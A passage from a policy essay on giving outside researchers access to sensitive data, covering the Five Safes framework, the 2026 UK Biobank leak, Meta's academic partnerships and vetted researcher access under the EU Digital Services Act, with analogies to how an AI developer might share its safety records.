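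I think they are right about the numbers, but that is not enough to rescue the label.

An outsider learns almost nothing from hearing that a scheme follows the Five Safes unless someone independent has checked its answers to the framework's questions. Green and Ritchie come close to agreeing. They mention a British government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant" and call the phrase meaningless.

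The critics also object that the framework does not prioritise strong technical protection. They favour differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to statistics so that no one person's record makes much difference to them, and complain that the framework ranks it no higher than older methods that attackers have already defeated. Green and Ritchie reply that the right tool depends on the circumstances. Differential privacy can prevent outputs from revealing personal information, but how much noise to add depends on who the users are and where they work. Sometimes the problem is that a researcher is badly trained, and restricting her results does not fix that.

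A fixed preference for differential privacy would indeed be a mistake, if only because differential privacy cannot protect a memo. But Green and Ritchie do not answer the more general complaint that the framework doesn't rank controls that prevent an action above controls that only ask people not to take it. A locked system and a signed promise can both count as an answer to the question about settings, even though the locked system usually gives better protection.

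The two sides disagree less about how the framework handles change over time. Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts say that it assesses risk once, at the start, although people's motives and projects change and new public datasets make it easier to identify people in the data. The Australian Computer Society had made a similar point when it proposed extra "safes" for the life cycle of data and the response to accidents. Green and Ritchie think that the existing five can cover both, and they teach people to treat each stage of handling data as a new problem. That is good advice, but a careless data holder can answer all five questions on the first day and never return to them, so most of this criticism still holds.

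Finally, the critics point out that Australian privacy law already sets out when an organisation may disclose personal information. They argue that the Five Safes adds a second, vaguer test, and that people lose rights where it replaces the first. South Australia, for example, had written the framework into a data-sharing act but had no privacy law for its public sector. Green and Ritchie answer this in a reply to two other scholars, who wanted a separate "safe law". They say that lawfulness already belongs under "safe projects", and that modern data protection laws also weigh several safeguards together instead of setting absolute standards.

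Whether this objection holds depends on the country. Britain accredits researchers under one statute, and another makes it a crime, with narrow exceptions, to re-identify people in de-identified data. With those laws in place, the five questions do no harm. They are no substitute for such laws where none exist, which is roughly the position a voluntary scheme run by an AI developer would start from.

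Underlying all four points is a disagreement about how the parts of the framework fit together. Supporters often compare it to a graphic equaliser, the row of sliders on a sound system, where turning one up makes up for turning another down. The critics compare it to a house of cards. They say that if the people turn out to be untrustworthy, the project description may be false and the secure system may not hold, because a determined user can photograph or record a remote screen. Green and Ritchie agree that the parts depend on one another, but it is still disputed whether one strong control can save a scheme when another fails.

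### The test at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a charity that says it follows the Five Safes, holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers it recruited between 2006 and 2010. In April 2026 it discovered that people in China were offering its data for sale. The inquiry that followed shows in unusual detail how the framework works in practice. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June.

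From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data, which contained no names or addresses, to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure, share them with nobody and delete them when the project ended. By mid-2024, tens of thousands of researchers on more than 4,000 projects had received copies. A controlled online platform opened to all researchers in 2021, mainly because the new genome data were too big to download, and from mid-2024 nearly all new work had to take place there.

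The downloaded copies leaked mostly through carelessness. Journals commonly require scientists to publish their code, and some scientists posted participants' records along with their code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The committee does not say how many people's records appeared this way. It reports that about 700 institutions had failed to confirm that they had deleted their data after their contracts ended.

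Moving to the platform should prevent most new accidents of this kind, because researchers will have no copy on their computers to upload by mistake, but it does not remove the copies they have already downloaded. In April 2026 around 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data, and the last of them will not end until April 2027. Inoue (2026) uses the UK Biobank case in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* to argue that oversight has to continue after a researcher gains access, and the missing confirmations are good evidence for that view.

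The data on sale in April came from the platform itself. On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, e-mailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Alibaba group. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records. Alibaba removed them, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

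The hospitals gave explanations for two of the three cases, which UK Biobank could not verify, and the third is still unexplained. One hospital said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login, exported data and advertised them. Another said a temporary employee did much the same.

Their method was simple. The platform blocked downloads of UK Biobank's original files but let researchers download files they had made themselves, since they needed their results for publication. Nobody checked what was in those files. A user could therefore alter a table of participants' records, save it as a new file and download it as though it were a result. This broke rules that researchers had been trained on, but no technical control prevented it.

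The number of people affected is uncertain. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reported that the health information of 500,000 people had been listed for sale, and one seller claimed to have records on every participant. But UK Biobank saw only screenshots of part of that dataset, and the one extract of individual records it obtained from another listing was also partial. Everyone in the study may have been affected, but the true figure could be much lower. UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation.

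UK Biobank had an answer to each of the five questions, which the committee's report sets out:

| Question | UK Biobank's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Only approved health research in the public interest | Staff traced the data on sale to approved projects |
| People | It vets all researchers | At least two sellers were unregistered and used colleagues' logins |
| Settings | A contract with strict security requirements, and later the platform | The platform let users download files they had made |
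| Outputs | It reviews researchers' publications | Nobody reviewed files as they left the platform |
| Data | It removes names and other identifiers | This held, as far as anyone knows |

At a British statistical agency, "safe outputs" means that staff inspect results before release. UK Biobank used the term for reading papers after researchers had published them, which can catch a carelessly prepared table but cannot prevent data theft. A month before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes.

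UK Biobank knew about the gap too. It had begun to specify an automated output check in March 2025, and had agreed with the government and the health service that year to keep family doctors' records off the platform until the check was ready. It left the other data available in the meantime. UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand would have taken more than 80 full-time staff. The notice of the platform's suspension went to 28,582 researchers.

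The case gives both metaphors some support. When researchers shared their logins, the vetting of people failed and caused the platform's protection to fail too, as in the house of cards metaphor. But a working output check would probably have stopped the files whoever was logged in, and the committee expects such a check to prevent a repeat. One strong control can therefore save a scheme if it does not rely on the same people behaving well, although a patient thief could still copy records from the screen.

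UK Biobank learned of the listings from a tip-off. It had paid a company to search the internet for stolen data, and its platform provider monitored for unusual downloads, but neither alerted it to the listings. The committee's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have known without the tip-off. The US research data centers check outputs and ban remote work from overseas, which would have made this theft much harder.

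UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April. It planned a modest repair at first, with Collins promising in *A message to our participants* a strict limit on the size of files researchers could take out, and daily monitoring. UK Biobank told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. The committee then decided the platform should stay shut until an output check was in place. Researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines and analyses that had stopped halfway.

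The later plan was stricter. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that the platform would reopen in phases from September, at first with no downloads. Staff would then check results by hand, with limited capacity, until an automated system took over by early 2027. Only researchers and institutions that had completed their training, filed their reports and deleted old data would regain access. UK Biobank also extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

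The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an outside security firm had confirmed the platform met its security requirements, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health service data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December, describes a staged reopening.

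The committee also wants outside research into how easily someone could identify participants, given what newer AI models can do. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre urged UK Biobank to repeat that review regularly, which is a practical version of the critics' point about time.

The British government still favours the framework despite this. In July the health department published guidance on protecting genomic data that focuses on the Five Safes, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). That is reasonable, since the five questions identified the right weakness and UK Biobank had answered one of them poorly, but no outsider had the power to reject that answer. Under the current timetable, the platform should be ready for the health service to assess for accreditation by the end of 2027.

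## Meta's research partnerships with academics

Statistical agencies and UK Biobank mostly hold data about other people. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021, is in a position closer to Larkfield's. Researchers want its data to find out whether its own products do harm. It has nonetheless set up two large voluntary schemes to share data with academics.

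### Social Science One

The first scheme began in 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford negotiated it with Facebook and founded an organisation, Social Science One, to run it. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) describe the standoff they wanted to end, in which companies let consultants see everything but insist on approving what they publish, while outside academics can publish what they like but can't see the data.

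Their solution was to split academics into two groups. A small core of senior scholars would sign confidentiality agreements, see Facebook's data and internal policies, and give up the right to publish from them. This group would work out which questions the data could answer, then hold an open competition for other academics. The winners would receive a particular dataset and could publish without Facebook's approval. The core group would vouch for the data. If Facebook withheld something the group needed, the group would have to say so publicly, without asking permission.

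Eight foundations with varied politics pooled their money, so neither Facebook nor any single donor paid for a study. Facebook still chose the general topic, helped to appoint the co-chairs, and could step in if a project threatened users' privacy, a court case or the company's competitive position. King and Persily accepted this control because they thought no company would share data on other terms.

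Splitting academics into two groups in this way would also work for prose, such as Larkfield's risk report.

Facebook's delays soon tested the duty to speak out. In August 2019 the foundations recommended winding the project down unless Facebook delivered the promised data by 30 September, according to the Social Science Research Council (2019), the non-profit that handled the grants. Facebook missed the deadline. In a public statement that December, the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One called the situation "untenable". They had received only a cut-down dataset of little scientific value, and funders were starting to withdraw.

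The full dataset arrived two months later. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, say the work took twenty months instead of the two they had expected. Facebook lacked the systems to share data safely, and it sometimes argued that privacy law prevented researchers from analysing individuals' data even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that it was Facebook that had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after Cambridge Analytica. The public statement may have sped up the release, but the academics had no other way to put pressure on Facebook.

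### Noise, a cut-off and a missing half

The dataset covered 38 million web links that people had publicly shared on Facebook more than 100 times. It gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each link, broken down by country, age and sex. To satisfy its lawyers, Facebook applied differential privacy, adding random noise to the counts.

If 500,000 people clicked a link and 40 of them were women over 65 in Malta, noise that typically moves a count by 100 or so would hardly change the total but would make the figure for the Maltese women useless. King and Persily accept that the noise made some valid questions impossible to study. Noise can also bias a result, for example by making a real relationship look weaker than it is, so they developed methods and software to correct for the bias.

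The 100-share cut-off also inflated the proportion of clicks that went to fake news. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to their study *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative panel of internet users. In December 2018, fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks from Facebook, but 10% of clicks in Facebook's dataset. People who see a fake story are more likely to share it publicly than people who see other links, so fake stories are more likely to clear the cut-off. Facebook's cut-off therefore distorted the answer to one of the main questions researchers wanted to ask, whereas the Census Bureau's minimum counts mostly hide small groups.

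In September 2021, Facebook announced that the US figures were wrong because they left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect, roughly half of its American users. It blamed a "technical error". Fabio Giglietto, of the University of Urbino, had found that the data did not match a report on popular posts that Facebook had just published, according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. One researcher said that 47 people had joined the company's apology call and that all their projects were at risk. Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that some researchers had lost months of work and that doctorates were in danger.

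The mistake in the data was probably an accident. When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis on the corrected data, the share of clicks on fake news fell from 10% to 7%, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse. That is only one study, but a company falsifying its figures would be unlikely to do that.

The flaw had nonetheless lasted for about a year and a half, in a scheme designed so that trusted academics could vouch for the data. A comparison with material Facebook had published for another purpose exposed it. The 2019 statement, which Giglietto signed, had asked for independent auditors to verify platforms' data. An access scheme for safety documents would need the same kind of independent check.

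### The 2020 election study

By then Facebook had begun a more ambitious project, on how its platforms affected the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who chaired committees at Social Science One, led the outside team and picked 15 other academics. Facebook (2020) announced the main rules at the start:

- Facebook would bear the cost of the research but pay the academics nothing.
- The two sides would preregister each study, writing down their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result.
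- Facebook could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not veto findings.
- Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, would observe the project and report on it publicly.

The lead academic authors also had the final say over the analysis and the text, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. But only Meta's staff handled the raw data on individual users. The academics could have seen it by becoming temporary employees, as others who work with social media companies often do, but they wanted no financial tie to Meta. Instead, they checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

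Academics working with Meta ran experiments on a scale that no outsider could have managed alone. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Meta advertised one study to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 agreed to take part. The researchers showed some participants the newest posts first and hid reshared posts from others. An experiment on leaving the platforms for six weeks involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In a sample of more than 60,000 users, Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from some users' feeds and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. The changes to the feed altered what people saw, sometimes a great deal, but did not measurably change how polarised they were.

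### Independence by permission

Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He published his report, *Independence by Permission*, in *Science* in 2023 and discussed it with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but said the project should not be a model for later ones. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* quotes his conclusion that "independence by permission is not independent at all".

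He objected mainly to what happened before the data were analysed. Meta would let the academics switch existing features off, but not invent new ones that might reduce polarisation. Its researchers also suggested finishing first the experiments that they privately expected to show the smallest effects. The suggestion was reasonable, since those experiments were also the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed. As a result, though, the first headlines, in July 2023, largely cleared Facebook of blame.

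One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, an academic remarked that the data would have been useful, and a Meta researcher replied that it could have been done. Another team on the project was already using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

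Larkfield could treat a visiting researcher the same way. If she asks whether the filter failed in March, an employee can truthfully say no, because somebody had deliberately switched it off. To find that out, she needs to see an index of the records or question staff who are free to volunteer what they know. Wagner therefore wants legal protection for company researchers who speak openly.

Meta gave a more favourable account of the arrangement in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), saying that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said the first papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this went beyond the findings, and that hardly anyone serious had blamed social media alone.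 The academics persuaded Meta not to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but no rule about vetoes could stop the company from giving its own account afterwards.

Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, go further and call such projects "performative collaboration". They point out that the academics came from a circle that already had ties to Meta. They also complain that the researchers used a stricter statistical test than Meta's own studies of its benefits had used. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump slightly, and the result would have been statistically significant by itself, but it wasn't after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

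The complaint about how the researchers were selected is fair, although Wagner notes that some members of the team were longstanding critics of Meta. The complaint about the statistical adjustment is weaker. A study that tests many outcomes will find a few effects by chance if it doesn't adjust for the number of tests, so the team was right to adjust, and the problem is with studies that use looser standards.

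Because the academics refused Meta's money, they relied on their own institutions' resources for research assistants and a public relations firm, which scholars in many countries could not do. Other researchers can now apply to analyse the project's data in a secure research environment, according to Princeton University, but the principal investigator must hold the highest degree in their field.

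### The feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first four papers, led by Andrew Guess of Princeton, compared Facebook's ordinary ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

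But for part of that time, the ranked feed was not Meta's usual one. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used the Social Science One dataset to look for the changes' effect. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from 3 November.

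The effect of the emergency changes can be estimated roughly. If the untrustworthy share of the newest-first feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. Had the changes cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, and the gap between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%. However, the drop covered only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and allowing for that gives a gap of about 32%. Facebook's normal algorithm would still show a smaller share of untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, but by a narrower margin than the experiment found. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the election probably brought a surge of misinformation.

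Guess and his co-authors partly answered this criticism in their original paper, which warned that the results might have been different under another ranking system. Random assignment also made their comparison of the two feeds, as they ran that autumn, a fair one. The Wall Street Journal had described some of the emergency measures in October 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, so they were not wholly secret. These points defend the measurement, but not the broader conclusion that many readers drew about Facebook's algorithm in normal times.

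Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the changes to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. The comparison is a little harsh, because Meta had an obvious reason to act during a tense election whether or not anyone was studying it. But preregistration applied only to the people analysing the experiment, so Meta did not have to register changes to the product, and the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect.

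In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned users of X to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023, and found that the algorithmic feed moved their political opinions in a conservative direction. The platform and year were different, so this doesn't refute the Facebook result, but it is a good reason not to generalise from the Facebook result.

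### The end of CrowdTangle

Many researchers did not need a partnership because they used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Journalists were its main users at first, and Social Science One helped academics get access while they waited for the delayed dataset. Users did not need Meta to approve their research questions before they could track, for example, how a false story spread.

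Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. It had already spent several years limiting the tool and had stopped admitting new users, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). The European Commission and members of Congress from both parties warned that closing it was risky. Meta replied that a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, was more comprehensive and would help the company meet new legal requirements.

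The new library may well hold more, but fewer people can use it. According to The Washington Times (2024), applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit whose main purposes include research. This requirement excludes most commercial newsrooms.

Meta broke no law by closing CrowdTangle, and other access has declined with less notice. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had not updated the Social Science One dataset since 2022. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements through a browser extension, which it called unauthorised. Their leader, Laura Edelson, told Engadget that the company was silencing them because their work often drew attention to its problems.

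A company's power to withdraw access also affects researchers who still have it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that some may hold back findings from data they collected themselves, for fear of losing the data that the company supplies. There is no way to count the papers withheld for this reason. Most arrangements for outside review of AI developers' unpublished risk reports also depend on the developer's continued consent.

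The EU has since given approved researchers a legal right to some platform data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) proposes an independent intermediary for Britain, with powers set by statute. A 2025 act has laid the groundwork for it. The intermediary would take on some of the work that Social Science One attempted, without depending on Meta's goodwill.

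## Vetted researchers under the EU's Digital Services Act

Meta could withdraw its data at any time because no law obliged it to share any. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a right to data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and can fine those that break the rules up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In August 2026 it decided that ChatGPT qualified, so researchers will soon be able to request some of OpenAI's records.

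The right covers only research on "systemic risks" in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health, children and mental well-being. Each company on the list must assess the risks of its own service, reduce them and submit to an independent audit.

The companies publish these assessments and audits every year, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls them "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". A company may also cut confidential passages from the public version, as long as it gives the regulators the full text and its reasons for the cuts. Anyone who doubts the published account therefore needs the underlying data to check it.

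### Public data, from the platform

Suppose Marta Silva, a psychologist at a Portuguese university, suspects that a video platform called Vidi steers teenagers towards videos about extreme dieting. She could start by counting the videos and how often people share them. Anyone can look this up on Vidi's pages, but nobody can collect data on a million videos by hand. Article 40(12) requires Vidi to give her access to such public data "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible.

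Silva applies directly to Vidi, and no regulator vets her or makes the request for her. According to *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, she must show that she is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding, can keep the data secure, and needs the data to study a systemic risk. She does not have to work at a university.

This leaves the first decision with the platforms, which decide very differently. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports a talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that platforms disagree about which data are public and do not always respond to researchers' inquiries. Elsewhere Bruns notes that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters.

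In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision in detail. Marsh and Seiling both work for organisations that campaign for access or track it, but much of their account is based on X's internal documents, which the Commission had reviewed.

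For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It mentioned only three employees who worked on requests, all part-time. X would ask applicants for more information on one point and then reject them on another. It steered rejected applicants towards its paid service, where equivalent data cost at least $5,000 a month.

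X also read the law narrowly. It turned away researchers outside the EU and argued that a project had to be "directly and exclusively" about risks in the EU. That would exclude a study of foreign governments' interference in elections around the world, even if it covered several European elections. The Commission disagreed. Research may look at other countries if that helps to explain a risk in the EU, and the researcher may live anywhere.

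The Commission also decided that a platform may not charge for this access or forbid qualified researchers to scrape its public pages (collect them automatically). These researchers do not need permission first, but in practice a platform might still block a scraper it does not recognise, and the researcher would then have to show that she qualifies.

The rules are clear, but enforcement has been slow. The duty began in 2023, and the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Even if X keeps to the plan, researchers will have waited more than three years. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's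 *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision in January 2026, before the Commission had prepared a public version, and said they had obtained it under subpoena. Someone had redacted most of the acceptance figures but missed the 4.7%. An AI developer that gives confidential documents to one government will reasonably want to know which other governments can obtain them.

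### Non-public data, through a regulator

Silva mainly wants to know what Vidi chose to show teenagers, which no public page records. She therefore needs Article 40(4), which covers data the public cannot see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure. Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reports that the act came into force on 29 October 2025.

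Under this route, a regulator decides whether to grant access, and the platform has to comply. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA. If Vidi's European headquarters are in Dublin, the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes the final decision. Silva can apply to it directly or through the Portuguese coordinator, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the file. Coimisiún na Meán encourages the second option because it expects many applications. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

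She applies through an online portal that the Commission runs, and has to meet seven conditions:

- She belongs to a research organisation. This can be a civil society group, if it does scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission.
- She is independent of commercial interests. Declaring a conflict openly does not cure it.
- She discloses who is funding the project.
- She can keep these particular data secure and confidential, and has described how.
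- She needs the data she is asking for, and for as long as she is asking.
- The research is about systemic risks in the EU and what the platform does to reduce them.
- She will publish her results free of charge.

A researcher whose application succeeds is vetted only for that request. She needs a new application to study a second platform, add a colleague to the team, keep the data for longer or use it for another project. Coimisiún na Meán also expects her to have considered, before applying, whether public data would be enough (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

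To apply, Silva needs some idea of what data Vidi has. The academics who worked with Meta had to rely on its staff to tell them what data it had, and the staff sometimes didn't. The delegated act requires each platform to publish a catalogue of data that researchers can request, which should include data on the risks in the platform's own assessments. The catalogue need not be complete, and Silva may request data that it doesn't list. The catalogues are a good idea, but platforms have so far carried it out badly. Weller called them underdeveloped and "highly superficial".

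If the Irish regulator approves the application, it sends Vidi a "reasoned request" that describes the data and sets when access begins and ends. The regulator publishes a summary on the portal, so other researchers can see what data it has approved.

The request also specifies how Silva will see the data. For monthly totals, a file sent by Vidi would be enough. For the viewing histories of individual teenagers, the regulator could require a secure research environment, run by Vidi or by a third party. The operator has to prevent unauthorised copying and removal of data, give each researcher her own login, keep logs and supply enough computing power. A third party is the better choice if Silva does not want Vidi to learn from the logs which of its decisions she suspects.

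These requirements do not explicitly include an output check. UK Biobank's platform had logins and monitoring too, and users still downloaded participants' records disguised as results. A careful regulator would add the check as a condition, which the act allows.

Vidi cannot add conditions that are not in the reasoned request, such as restricting standard analytical tools or requiring Silva to delete the data early. It must also give her the documentation she needs to understand the data, including changelogs, which record when engineers altered a system. A changelog would have helped the academics who studied Facebook's feed in 2020, because Meta was making emergency changes to the feed during their experiment.

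The act also settles the argument over privacy law that held up Social Science One. A reasoned request under the DSA legally obliges the company to provide the data, and EU privacy law allows companies to process personal information to meet a legal obligation. Silva still has to show that her own use is lawful and that she has assessed the risk to the teenagers.

### When the platform objects

Under the DSA, Vidi can ask for changes within 15 days, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case, it must propose another way to meet the purpose of the request.

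The regulator has to test these claims. If Vidi says the data do not exist, the regulator asks for reasons and considers whether the problem is permanent. Such questioning might have helped the academics when Meta refused them data on who follows whom. If Vidi says that access would be dangerous, the regulator weighs how likely and severe the harm is, and whether the conditions already set would prevent it. The regulator can consult experts, who must have no ties to either side.

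The most important passage for an AI developer is in the act's introduction, where the Commission states that commercial considerations should not lead to automatic refusal. They are instead a reason to change how the researcher gets access, perhaps with stricter security. Suppose the DSA covered Larkfield, whose training record is both a trade secret and evidence about safety. Larkfield could insist that a researcher read the record in a secure environment, but could not refuse her access simply because a rival would also want to read it. The introduction to an EU law guides its interpretation but is not binding by itself, so a court would make the final decision.

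A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The regulator may decline to take part, and the mediator cannot impose a result. If the talks fail, the regulator's decision stands. The time limits are as follows:

| Step | Who acts | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse the application | Regulator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
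| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Finish the mediation | Both | 40 working days |

If a platform uses every step, the process can take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months, assuming the regulator meets its own deadline and nobody goes to court. The law firm Matheson, which advises on the Irish procedure, notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a platform may also appeal in Ireland against the reasoned request itself if it thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data. The regulator can withdraw access at any time if the researcher stops meeting the conditions.

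The delegated act does not give the platform a right to approve findings, though the regulator may take proposed non-disclosure agreements into account when it sets the terms. Publishing could still be difficult because vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to a scientific journal's reviewers, who therefore have no direct way to check a result they doubt. Another team could apply for the same data but would have to go through the whole procedure itself. The errors in Meta's US figures went unnoticed for a long time although many researchers were using them, and a mistake would be harder to find in a dataset that only one team has seen.

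### The first year

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on the day the portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study TikTok's role in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Political live streams and hidden payments to influencers seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tools did not deliver reliably, and for non-public material, including posts users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines.

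Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected their application in February 2026, after about 80 working days. They had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in English or Irish, the only languages the regulator accepts. They had also said too little about their independence, how they would keep the data secure, why they needed it, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

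Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how to put Article 40 into practice. Even so, the team prepared the request as they would a grant application, and found that the regulator treated it as a legal procedure whose outcome somebody might challenge in court. They now describe it as "an institutional application with a researcher's face", which needs the university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This requirement will favour universities that can spare such people, much as the US research data centers favour those that can pay the fees.

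Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for the failure, and accept that access to such sensitive data should be hard to get. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance. Their case shows that an early application could fail on paperwork, but not whether a well-prepared one would succeed.

Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were about social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had access yet, though he thought the process was improving. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that national regulators were getting closer to granting access.

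Four months later, on 16 September, Weller said that regulators had still approved none of the requests for non-public data, and that they put applicants through several rounds of questions before even considering approval. By then, the 80 working days had run out for all 49 of the applications that regulators had in May. Each must therefore have been refused, been withdrawn, or gone past the normal limit. The US statistical agencies, which have decades of practice, usually decide much faster on an application for one agency's data.

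There is one report to the contrary. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote on 4 September that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google. AlgorithmWatch itself describes making a request in the first week the rules applied, and Weller spoke twelve days after the article appeared. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably meant that AlgorithmWatch was using the procedure for requesting access.

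The system may still work. It has been open for little more than a year, and one small country's regulator handles most of the big platforms. Trial requests made before the delegated act existed had gone no better. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 of them across all the member states in 2024, which produced no meaningful data. Researchers do seem to want the access. In spring 2025, 116 of them answered Coimisiún na Meán's survey about the applications they planned and the obstacles they expected.

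Social Science One, which was voluntary, also started slowly, taking twenty months to release its full dataset. There is no evidence yet on whether data leaks under the DSA, because no vetted researcher has received confidential data.

### Whether a document counts as data

Article 40 gives access to "data", but neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines the word. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. Historians and many social scientists also count letters, minutes and memos as data. Most of an AI developer's safety documentation is prose, so a narrow reading would exclude the parts researchers need most.

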